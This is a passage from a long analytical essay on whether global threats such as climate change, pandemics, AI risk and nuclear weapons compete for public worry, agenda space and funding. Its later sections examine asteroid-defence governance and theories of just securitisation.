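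The pandemic was a better test because it was sudden, frightening and mostly unrelated to the climate. The most useful studies are panels, which question the same people before and after an event. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or about a tenth of the typical spread in people's answers (an effect size of 0.09). Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans.

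Evensen and colleagues then asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. Respondents were almost evenly split for the United Kingdom, with 43 per cent choosing COVID-19 and 42 per cent climate change, but for the world as a whole 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19. Youth climate strikes and Australian wildfires also occurred during the fourteen months between the surveys, and might have raised concern about climate change, offsetting any decline caused by the pandemic. But people who had heard about those events did not change their views any differently from people who had not.

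In Norway, worry about climate change declined slightly. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, followed 7,998 people from January 2020, before the virus reached the country, to January 2021. Among everyone who answered in each year, average worry about climate change fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, again less than a tenth of the typical spread. In a subsample of 2,065, the people most afraid of infection did not lose the most worry about the climate, which is evidence against the idea that one worry displaced the other. People born since 1980 showed no significant decline, although they feared the virus about as much as most older groups did. But worry about infection was fairly low in Norway, so it may have been too weak to displace much worry about the climate.

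Elsewhere, worry about the two threats rose together. Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that climate concern increased slightly across 28 European countries between 2020 and 2021, and that people who feared the virus more also tended to worry more about the climate. Błaszczyk and Dyczek found a similar pattern in wartime Ukraine, where they surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians by telephone in autumn 2023. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely. About 56 per cent of this group were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those the war had affected least. After allowing for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the most affected group as in the least affected.

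One explanation is that a disaster makes other disasters easier to imagine. Another is that more anxious people give high answers to every question about danger. The Ukrainian survey was conducted only once, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does count against the idea that a severe threat close to home stops people from worrying about a distant one.

A weakness of all these surveys is that someone who rates their worry about the virus at five out of five can give the climate a five as well. Questions about policy come closer to a real choice, and their results are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek report an experiment in which Europeans who were reminded of COVID-19 or Russian aggression were less supportive of climate policies than those who heard only about the climate. But an experiment in Germany found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support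 climate action. People may therefore stay just as worried about a threat but change what they want governments to do first.

### Do stories about AI catastrophe distract people?

The complaint about AI is more specific than the finite pool of worry. It is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British.

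The experiment divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

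The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating compared with no headlines. A distraction effect would appear as negative numbers in the last three rows.

| What participants rated | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second experiment (3,000) | Third experiment (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not compared | +0.25 |
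| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not compared | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not compared | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not compared | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only negative effect is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. After the same correction, only the two effects in the first experiment and the effect on existential harm in the third were clearly different from zero. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

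This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage, and no evidence about editors, regulators or donors, who have to choose what to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

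*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers an institutional version of the complaint, in which talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which attracts investment and gives technology executives more influence, and both distract from present harms. The paper replies that the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. It accepts that executives who resist regulation could distract from present harms, but doubts that they owe their prominence to talk of extinction. Trends in funding are hard to interpret for the same reason, since two things that grow together may share a cause.

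### Space on the agenda

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk explained how institutions choose which problems to address. They treated public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas", such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at one time. Limits on a newspaper's pages and reporters, or on a parliamentary committee's days for hearings, set this capacity. *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* summarises the model as holding that a problem's objective size does not determine whether it enters an arena.

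Dramatic, novel problems that suit an arena's politics have an advantage in gaining attention, but they need new drama to keep it. Attention in one arena also generates attention in others, since a newspaper story can prompt a hearing, which produces more stories. A problem that succeeds in one arena therefore tends to spread to others, and can take attention from competing problems in all of them.

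Different accounts of what the problem is can also compete for attention within a single subject. Nuclear weapons were still in the news when campaigners for a Nuclear Weapons Convention lost press coverage, but most of the coverage had gone to non-proliferation. The anti-nuclear movement's closest competitor may well be another nuclear agenda rather than AI or the climate.

The pandemic shows that one global threat can sharply reduce attention to another. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. On a typical day before late March 2020, 0.25 per cent of the links mentioned climate change or global warming. Over the next four and a half months, 0.05 per cent did, a fall of 80 per cent. The number of climate links also fell, so an increase in links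 about the virus does not fully explain the drop. Climate links recovered during the wildfires that autumn, most strongly in the western states, and then declined again.

Evensen and colleagues found something similar in almost 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent in the following months, a drop of 56 per cent. Only 1.5 per cent of tweets contained "covid". If the pandemic had displaced all other subjects equally, it would have had to take up more than half of all tweets to cause that drop. The people who usually posted about the climate must have changed the subject more than most, or had less to post about.

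The COVID-19 pandemic removed occasions for discussing other threats, which probably reduced attention to them regardless of how many threats people can attend to at once. Governments postponed the 2020 UN climate conference by a year, and school strikers could not gather in the streets. The NPT review conference planned for spring 2020 did not meet until August 2022.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. An earlier presentation of the research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. People who became more worried about the virus tended to become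 more worried about the climate too. Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

This distinction resolves some of the disagreement between studies. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, for example, reports fewer climate tweets on days with more COVID-19 cases and presents this as support for Weber's hypothesis. But tweet counts measure what people talk about, and people can still fear a danger they have stopped discussing.

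Even agenda space is not completely fixed. *The rise and fall of global health issues* compared several health problems in 2019 and 2020. COVID-19 received 26 times as much news coverage in 2020 as diabetes, the next most covered, yet coverage of diabetes and HIV/AIDS also increased. Diabetes makes COVID-19 more dangerous, so reporters had a new reason to write about diabetes. A threat can gain attention from a larger one if people see a connection, much as local concerns gained from the war on terror or from climate change in the Arctic.

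### Campaigners and their gatekeepers

Campaigning organisations also have to be selective. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied why they take up some causes and reject others that seem just as serious. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) and the book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Carpenter argues that much depends on a few well-connected organisations, which in weapons campaigns include Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They act as gatekeepers because smaller groups, donors, journalists and diplomats look to them to learn which causes are serious. A cause gains allies quickly if they adopt it but may stay on the margins for years if they decline it, however hard its supporters work.

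The amount of suffering a weapon causes does not explain the two organisations' choices well. Both campaigned against lasers designed to blind soldiers, which governments banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. Activists against depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells, formed an international coalition in 2003 but never won comparable support. The harm from a blinding laser is obvious, while the health effects of depleted uranium are disputed and hard to trace to a particular shell.

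For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and three colleagues asked several dozen practitioners how organisations decide which causes to adopt. The practitioners mentioned the qualities of the person promoting a cause, the potential adopter's resources and mandate, and the political climate. But when they judged particular causes, they talked most about the nature of the issue and relations within the network. They wanted to know who else was working on a cause, whether it fell within another organisation's territory, and how it would affect their existing partnerships.

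Gatekeepers can help an issue gain attention, as happened with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. A small group of academics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, formed a committee to press for limits in 2009 but won little support from the major organisations. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, was running by April 2013, and governments agreed that November to hold talks. The technology had not changed enough in that year to explain the difference. However, American drone strikes had drawn attention to remote warfare, and this attention may have influenced both Human Rights Watch and the governments.

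Nuclear disarmament also benefited from a gatekeeper, the ICRC. In April 2010 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva that no country could adequately help the victims of a nuclear explosion. The NPT's members adopted their sentence on humanitarian consequences a month later. The ICRC had opposed nuclear weapons since 1945, but it now put them at the centre of its diplomacy. It could do so without neglecting its usual work because campaigners were describing the bomb as a humanitarian problem.

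Carpenter's research thus suggests that causes compete with each other, but only to a limited extent. A gatekeeper's staff can run only a few campaigns at once, and their endorsement would carry less weight if they gave it to every cause. But campaigns can share people and methods. The British group Article 36 and the Dutch group PAX helped lead both the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty and the one against autonomous weapons, and what they had learned from banning landmines and cluster munitions was useful in both.

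### Money for nuclear security and for AI risk

Governments pay for nuclear arsenals and most inspections, while private foundations support many of the independent analysts and campaigners who question official policy. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost about $95 billion a year from 2025 to 2034. Founders Pledge estimates that private donors worldwide gave roughly $50 million a year to nuclear security work at the start of the decade.

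The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago was one of the largest of these donors. In 2021 it announced that it would make a last round of grants and leave the field by the end of 2023. Founders Pledge estimates that the total after MacArthur left was little more than $30 million a year. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund continued to give, but for many small organisations no other donor could replace a MacArthur grant.

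By contrast, funding to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe grew. It hardly existed before 2015, when Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI safety. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimates that by 2023 the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, was spending about $46 million a year. Early in 2025 it offered another $40 million in a single call for technical research. One donor was therefore spending more on AI risk than all private donors were giving for nuclear security.

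The evidence that MacArthur moved its money from nuclear work to AI is poor. The foundation decided to leave the nuclear field more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it gave a different reason. Its goal was to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, and an evaluation found no realistic way to do so in the time it had allowed. In 2025, four years after that decision, MacArthur did join nine other foundations in promising $500 million over five years for work on AI, but that programme is mainly about AI's effects on work, education, culture and democracy, not the risk of extinction.

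Most of the money for AI risk also came from people who had never been important nuclear donors. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, helped create Skype. Some of these newcomers have given to nuclear causes because they were already interested in threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy paid for research on nuclear winter, and the Future of Life Institute offered about $4 million for studies of the effects of nuclear war. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI risk, hired the former head of the Carnegie Corporation's nuclear programme to start one of its own.

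Concern about AI has therefore brought some money into nuclear security. It could also have kept money out, if donors who would otherwise have replaced MacArthur chose AI instead. Grant records do not show such losses, so the evidence would have to come from donors who considered nuclear grants and rejected them to fund AI. Young researchers may also have gone into AI for the salaries, which would leave the nuclear field with fewer people even if no donor had switched.

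### Working on several threats at once

Some campaigners reject the idea that global threats compete for attention and want to address them together. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank in London, has run two projects to "de-silo" these threats by connecting specialists who normally work apart. Both relied on its network of younger nuclear experts and money from the Ploughshares Fund.

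In the first, BASIC's *De-siloing Existential Threats* (2023), five groups wrote about the arms industry, climate change, diversity in the nuclear profession, racism, and the injustices of uranium mining and nuclear testing. Only the climate change group paired nuclear weapons with another threat to all of humanity. The second project did more to connect existential threats. Penrose (2024), in *De-siloing Existential Threats II*, writes that they are "all competing for our attention" but are "inextricably linked". The project's groups studied AI and cyberattacks, the links between nuclear weapons and climate change, the proliferation risks of the pledge to triple nuclear power, and how different threats affect each other. One example of overlapping threats is the reported hacking of Sellafield, Britain's most hazardous nuclear site, which concerns specialists in computer security, nuclear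 safety and the environment.

The approach clearly helps when one piece of work serves two purposes. A study of how smoke from burning cities would cool the planet needs both nuclear and climate experts. An early-warning telescope reduces the danger from asteroids and weakens the case for a nuclear defence against them. Spisak and colleagues similarly advise presenting climate change and pandemics as connected problems, so that the public does not stop paying attention to one crisis when the next arrives.

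But linked threats can have conflicting remedies. At a joint meeting on nuclear power, climate experts might want more reactors while non-proliferation experts want strict limits on making fuel, and someone would still have to decide. A message about every threat at once may also lack the drama that Hilgartner and Bosk thought a problem needed. Penrose reports recommendations for more research funding, new education programmes and pooling resources with other fields. Pooling could save money on shared research, but the other proposals would need more money and staff. The projects drew on money from a nuclear donor, so they broadened what the nuclear field discussed without adding much to its resources.

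### Which is closest to a fixed sum?

Agenda space is the closest to a finite pool, especially where a timetable sets it. The NPT's members had four weeks in 2026, and the hours they spent on Iran were not available for disarmament. A newspaper or a social network can expand a little, and a related threat may gain coverage, but in 2020 climate posts fell far more than worry about the climate changed. The loss of a place on an agenda is often temporary, however. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) cites research in which attention to the climate later recovered towards its level before the pandemic.

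The attention of the main campaigning organisations is the next most limited, because recruiting more activists does not create another organisation like the Red Cross. One foundation's annual budget is fixed, but total funding can grow as newly wealthy donors support new causes. Public worry is the least limited. Anti-nuclear campaigners therefore have little reason to discourage public fear of AI, but good reason to care who writes the programme for the next conference.

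## Who should decide which threat comes first, and by what standard?

No one is responsible for ranking threats to humanity. At present, their order depends mostly on conference timetables, budgets and the fears of great powers. Dufek argues that defending the planet from asteroids would require someone to rank threats deliberately, and that whoever did so would amount to a world government. Floyd sets out moral conditions for emergency measures that apply no matter who takes them. Dufek overstates how much priority a threat needs, and Floyd's conditions offer no way to choose between two claims that both satisfy them.

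### Dufek's dilemma

Dufek sees a choice between two bad outcomes. If the world securitises asteroids, countries and communities lose much of their self-government, because everyone has to comply with the chosen response. If it does not, asteroids remain one concern among many, and humanity may not survive. He claims only that planetary securitisation and local self-government are incompatible, and calls himself agnostic about whether a world state is desirable.

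His route from asteroids to a world state has four steps:

1. Planetary defence works only if it takes absolute priority over other concerns.
2. Other causes make equally large claims, and supporters of planetary defence disagree among themselves, so somebody must have the authority to settle the matter.
3. Whoever can suspend the ordinary rules in order to settle it is sovereign, as Carl Schmitt held.
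4. The danger from asteroids never ends, so the emergency does not end either.

The claim about absolute priority is the least convincing, and Dufek wavers on it, writing of "absolute priority" in one passage and "complete or near-complete priority" in another. Absolute priority would mean that no other benefit could justify spending less on asteroids. Governments do not treat even their armies that way, since finance ministers refuse generals money every year. An ambulance with its siren on has priority over other vehicles, but only on the road and only under a traffic law that somebody else wrote. An asteroid mission might likewise need priority in using rockets and launch sites for a few years, without outranking the eradication of poverty.

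Dufek anticipates this reply and says that advocates cannot assume a limited authority would be enough, because that is the point in dispute. But he cannot assume it would fall short either, and the response to asteroid 2024 YR4, which did not have absolute priority, is some evidence that a limited authority can be enough.

His claim that somebody has to decide is better supported. In April 2025 the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) worked through an exercise about an invented asteroid. According to the exercise charts (SMPAG, 2025), someone had to decide whether to push the point of impact north or south until it left the Earth. A northward push would rule out kinetic impactors. Engineers could not settle the design of the impactors, or of spacecraft that push an asteroid with an ion beam, until someone chose a direction. Only the nuclear method could go ahead without that choice,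 and according to the charts, delay might leave it as the only workable one. Nuclear explosives therefore gain an advantage if nobody has the authority to choose.

Someone who can make such a decision is not necessarily sovereign. In January 2020 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over COVID-19, but it could not command the response, and governments chose their own measures. States can also give emergency powers to one person and let another decide when to grant them. In the Roman republic a consul appointed a dictator, usually on the senate's advice, for at most six months. The limit held for centuries, but Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. Dufek could fairly cite both men, and he does cite research showing that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund have become partly independent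 of the governments that created them. A limited authority can grow, which is a reason to design it carefully, but this does not show that it must become a world government.

Whether an emergency would become permanent, as Dufek fears, depends on what it covers. Asteroids in general will be a danger for as long as the solar system lasts, but the danger from any one asteroid ends once it hits or passes the Earth. Governments could declare an emergency over one asteroid and let it lapse when that asteroid had passed, while the search for others continued under ordinary law. An emergency declared to keep nuclear explosives ready for undiscovered asteroids would have no such end point, because the explosives would always be needed. The people employed to maintain them would also have an interest in keeping them. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras sees this in international counterterrorism, where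 so many institutions now depend on the threat that it has become very hard to desecuritise.

### Cooperation without a world state

Dufek draws the opposing view mainly from David Held, a political theorist who wanted to extend democracy beyond the state through a network of international institutions. Held thought that powerful states facing an undeniable danger can "gain much more from cooperation than from conflict", so they would protect the world out of self-interest, with no government above them.

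Dufek replies that protection from asteroids is a public good. Nobody can exclude a country from it, and protecting one country doesn't reduce the protection available to others. Each government would therefore like the others to pay. If some get away with not paying, the rest may stop too, so Dufek thinks there must be an authority strong enough to punish those that don't pay. He accepts that a large asteroid might bring people together, but by then it would be too late to design the institutions.

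The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) has a good answer to the argument about payment. Barrett distinguishes public goods that need contributions from nearly everyone, such as a stable climate, from those that need a single best effort, such as asteroid defence, where one successful mission protects everybody. A rich country that expected to lose a city would have reason to pay for the mission even if no other country contributed. The United States similarly built DART without waiting for every other country to pay a share.

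But a country that can save everyone by itself can also act without others' consent. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, presents the same problem. *Solar Geoengineering* (Floyd 2023) compares two proposals for regulating it. Elizabeth Chalecki and Lisa Ferrari would require the approval of the UN Security Council. Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl would let a democratic state act without that approval if climate change threatened its existence. Floyd objects that the first relies on global governance, which she considers preferable to action by one state or a small group but less likely. She thinks the second sets the threshold too high, because people can lose their way of life long before their country becomes uninhabitable.

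Held's reply is therefore more convincing about who would pay for planetary defence than about who would control it. Self-interest can persuade a great power to launch a mission, but it gives that power little reason to let others choose where the asteroid might hit if the deflection fails. Sears's finding that great powers tend to fear one another more than a common danger also suggests that rivals would distrust the mission.

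### Floyd's conditions for a just emergency

Floyd developed a theory of just securitisation by adapting the rules that philosophers use to judge whether a war is just. Floyd, Loader and colleagues (2022) summarise and debate it in *The morality of security*. The theory covers only measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, usually because of the harm they do or risk. It sets five conditions for when it is morally permissible to begin such measures.

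The table applies Floyd's conditions to two cases. The first is a standing nuclear capability, meaning explosives that a government has built and tested for use against asteroids and keeps ready even though no dangerous asteroid is known. The second is an emergency nuclear mission against a large asteroid that astronomers have confirmed is on a collision course. The verdicts are inferences from the conditions.

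| Condition | What it requires | Standing capability | Emergency mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just reason | A real threat to survival or essential character, with a sufficiently high probability | Doubtful | Met |
| Just referent object | People, or something that serves basic human needs | Met | Met |
| Right intention | A sincere aim of protecting the object named | Hard to verify | Easier to believe |
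| Proportionality | More expected good than expected harm | Unknown | Probably met |
| Chance of success | Better prospects than less harmful alternatives | Not met for most asteroids | Met if other methods would be too weak or too late |

Floyd judges whether a threat is real by the evidence available at the time, since certainty usually comes only afterwards. There is excellent evidence that large asteroids can hit the Earth, but the chance that an undiscovered one will do so is about one in 100,000 per century. Floyd requires a "sufficiently high" probability but gives no figure for it. If any chance of extinction is high enough, the standing capability could meet this condition, but so could emergency measures against almost anything.

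Whether planetary defence is justified can depend on the referent object, meaning what is to be protected. Schmidt had treated planetary defence as good because it protects the biosphere, but then credited Dufek with a change of mind, since an impact that destroyed only civilisation might allow the rest of nature to flourish. Floyd's theory avoids this difficulty because people matter in themselves, while states, species and ecosystems matter for what they contribute to human needs. Democracies are the only states that qualify for defence by emergency measures. An undemocratic government may still take such measures to protect people, so Floyd would not disqualify a Chinese or Russian mission because of who launched it.

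A government's intentions are hard to judge when it offers protection but also wants to keep or test its warheads. In 1996, China cited asteroid defence as a reason to continue nuclear tests, and other governments did not believe it. A government would seem more sincere if it offered inspections and agreed to dismantle unused devices.

To meet the condition on success, an emergency measure must have a better chance of working than the milder options, even if it is unlikely to work. Better telescopes and kinetic impactors could deal with most dangerous asteroids at much less risk. Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, finds that if governments also use non-nuclear methods, they may need nuclear ones only for the largest and most imminent impacts.

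The best case for keeping a nuclear device ready is an imminent asteroid impact. Howells (2024), writing for the Planetary Society, cites a study which found that a nuclear explosion beside a 100-metre asteroid, at least two months before impact, could blast 99.9 per cent of its mass out of the Earth's way. Howells also notes that any mission would take years to build and launch, so an unprepared government could not launch one at two months' notice. But a 100-metre asteroid would not end humanity, and a state can keep a rocket and spacecraft ready without testing a nuclear device in space. Floyd's conditions therefore seem to permit an emergency mission but not a standing nuclear capability, much as Green's narrow exception to the test ban would.

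### Permission, duty and authority

Satisfying the conditions makes an emergency measure permissible, but does not oblige anyone to take it. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that a duty normally arises only after plausible, less harmful options have failed. Until then, she thinks there is moral value in letting the actor choose. She makes an exception where the evidence already shows that milder options would not work. A government facing incoming missiles, for instance, need not try diplomacy first. Asteroid defence would often need the same exception, because a failed attempt with a kinetic impactor might leave no time for anything else.

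Just war theory usually reserves the decision to fight to a legitimate authority. Floyd leaves this condition out because groups other than states can take emergency measures, and because illegitimate governments also have a duty to protect people. She also does not require the consent of the people being protected. She expects her conditions on intention and the referent object to exclude anyone acting mainly for their own benefit, and argues that consent would do more to shield the actor from complaints than to protect the victims.

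That argument is unconvincing for asteroid deflection. A government might sincerely intend to save humanity and still choose a deflection path that would endanger another country if the mission failed. That country's consent would matter because it could insist on a different path or a second spacecraft in reserve.

Floyd argues that a state has an overriding duty to protect the people on its own territory, but accepts that the risk of death, instability or heavy expense can outweigh its duty to people elsewhere. Floyd's book *The Duty to Secure* (2024) assigns the UN Security Council an overriding duty to people who have no other protector. This duty covers threats that nobody intends, which the existing Responsibility to Protect does not. The Council is a plausible choice, but any of its five permanent members could veto action, and all five have nuclear weapons.

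### Two just claims

Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that may hit the Earth in fifteen years. One group of governments wants to test a nuclear device in space, which would break the 1963 treaty. Another group believes the test would lead several countries to resume weapons testing, and wants extraordinary sanctions to stop the test. Both groups are sincere and want to protect people from a real danger, and each has evidence that milder measures would fail. Floyd's conditions could permit both policies, but the world cannot carry out both.

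The conditions determine which cases pass but do not rank those that do. Proportionality does not break the tie, because damage to nuclear restraint counts as a harm of the test, and leaving people exposed to the asteroid counts equally as a harm of the sanctions. Deciding which harm is greater requires comparing the two dangers, and the proportionality condition provides no method for doing so.

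Floyd considers a related problem, in which emergency measures are the best option in ten cases but the actor has resources for only five. Her answer is to try less harmful options first, which will shrink some of the threats and produce better evidence about the rest. This is sensible advice when money or staff are short, although it might still leave more cases than the actor has resources for. It helps much less when the remedies conflict, as they do here, because more money would not let governments both hold the test and prevent it.

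Floyd does not present the theory as complete. She notes that after decades of work, just war scholars still disagree about how to weigh their own criteria against each other. Her respect for the actor's freedom to choose also has an awkward result. If two incompatible measures are both permissible, whoever is able to act makes the choice, which in the case of asteroids means a state with rockets and warheads.

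### A comparison of risks with invented numbers

An obvious way to rank the two dangers is to count the deaths each policy would prevent or cause. Suppose an impact has a chance *a* of happening in any year and would kill *D* people, while a nuclear war would kill *W*. If a standing nuclear capability would avert the impact but raise the yearly chance of nuclear war by *b*, it saves lives on average only if *a* × *D* is greater than *b* × *W*. If *D* and *W* are equal, *a* must be greater than *b*.

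This example uses invented numbers and assumes that an impact and a nuclear war would be equally deadly. The yearly chance of an impact that only the nuclear capability could avert is one in 20 million, or 50 in a billion. The yearly chance of nuclear war without the capability is one in 200, or 5 million in a billion. The table shows how the results change with the capability's effect on the chance of war. Its last three columns give yearly chances in a billion.

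| Invented effect on the chance of nuclear war | Change in war risk | Change in impact risk | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by one part in a million | +5 | −50 | −45 |
| Rises by one part in 100,000 | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Rises by one part in 10,000 | +500 | −50 | +450 |
| Falls by one part in 10,000 | −500 | −50 | −550 |

The capability makes people safer in the first row and less safe in the third, but the chance of war stays almost exactly one in 200 in both, and nobody could detect a difference that small. A record of *N* independent events determines their rate to within roughly one part in the square root of *N*, so measuring a change of one part in 100,000 would take a record of about ten billion nuclear wars. Expert judgement cannot detect it either, because experts' estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war differ by far more than one part in 100,000.

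The comparison becomes more useful once there is a known asteroid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth within ten years, or about one in 1,000 per year, and that only a nuclear explosive could stop it. The chance of nuclear war would then have to rise by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent a year, to cancel the benefit. It is debatable whether one internationally approved launch would raise the risk that much, though most people would probably doubt it. If the war would kill ten times as many people as the impact, a rise of a fiftieth would be enough, and that is harder to rule out.

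Baum has made the most serious attempt at the real calculation but could not reach a precise conclusion. A summary from GCRI, the research institute Baum directs, gives Baum's judgement, held with low confidence, that a nuclear deflection programme would tend to increase risk overall. The direction of the effect is uncertain because nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive but may also make it less likely by deterring governments from starting one.

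Baum's view has also changed. In a 2015 article reposted by Transcend Media Service, Baum thought that a stockpile reserved for asteroids "merits serious consideration" and should not, at first glance, interfere with disarmament. Four years of further work made Baum more doubtful but did not produce a figure for the effect on war. Baum returned to the subject in *Accounting for violent conflict risk in planetary defense decisions*, which adds that successful planetary defence could serve as a model for dealing with other global risks, including war. The example leaves out this possible benefit.

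When nobody can know the decisive number, governments should look first for measures that do not depend on it. A telescope that finds asteroids earlier lowers the risk of impact without raising the risk of war, so it is worth having whichever row of the table is right. The case for a nuclear test in space depends on a favourable guess about its effect on other governments, and it seems fair to expect those who want the test to justify that guess.

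### Who speaks for humanity?

Comparing total deaths treats humanity as a single population. Hobson and Corry distrust this approach, which they find in Sears's proposal for "existential security", a policy framework for protecting humanity from extinction. They point out that people are not equally exposed to extreme risks and have not contributed equally to them. In the past, people who claimed to speak for civilisation also excluded those they called savages.

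Hobson and Corry see a further danger in treating risks as threats, because emergency measures against every condition that might make harm possible would have no natural limit. They fear that a "global security elite" would carry out these measures within the existing international hierarchy and present its own interests as those of humanity. They also suspect that planetary security implies a global state, which they regard as a hazard. Dufek makes much the same connection but regards such a state as a requirement of planetary defence.

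Asteroid deflection illustrates Hobson and Corry's argument, because the countries with the rockets would have the most influence over who bore the risk of a failed attempt. But the possibility of abuse does not show that a danger is unreal, and Hobson and Corry do not explain how to protect people from a real one.

The Copenhagen School prefers to return issues to ordinary politics because of a similar worry about power. Hansen explains in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that an emergency can allow a government to withhold information, including facts that might have persuaded the public to end it. The public therefore has to accept the emergency on trust. An emergency is even harder to reverse once it becomes routine within institutions, because nobody has to defend it in public any more. Both points apply strongly to a nuclear deflection programme, since much of its design would be secret.

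Keeping an issue off the security agenda can also do harm. Hansen calls one form of desecuritisation "silencing", in which people who may be in danger lose the chance to say so. Her example comes from Megan MacKenzie's research on Sierra Leone after its civil war, where female former fighters did not get the funding and attention that male ones did. A country under the path of an asteroid could suffer in the same way if others insisted the matter was purely technical.

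Floyd thinks the COVID-19 pandemic has unsettled the belief that desecuritisation is morally better. The disease had killed well over five million people when she wrote, and lockdowns had saved lives. Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that officials in a crisis have time to consult moral conditions. Floyd replies that Britain first advised people with symptoms to stay at home a fortnight before it imposed a legally binding lockdown. Officials therefore had time to think, but infections were doubling every few days, so taking that time can let many more people become infected.

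An asteroid due in three years would present the same difficulty. If governments spent a year on ordinary negotiations, they could lose every option except a nuclear explosive. Refusing to declare an emergency would also leave the states able to launch a mission free to act without accepting any conditions. Hobson and Corry's objection and the Copenhagen School's preference therefore justify limiting an emergency, but not ruling one out.

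Floyd's rules for ending an emergency suggest some of the limits. Emergency measures must stop once the threat has gone, or immediately if they were unjust from the start. Ideally, the actors should announce the end publicly and then repair relations so that the emergency does not return. For an asteroid, governments could make any exemption from the nuclear treaties expire once it had passed, and have inspectors watch unused devices being dismantled.

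They could also divide the decision. Astronomers would report the danger, a broad group of states including those in the asteroid's path would authorise a response, and the states with the equipment would carry it out. Green's proposal for qualified majorities of experts and governments is similar. No group could both declare the emergency and act on it, so none would be the sovereign that Dufek describes.

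Dufek could rightly reply that such rules could not stop a nuclear power determined to ignore them. But a world state could do so only by first taking control of that power's weapons. Governments failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, when only one country had them.
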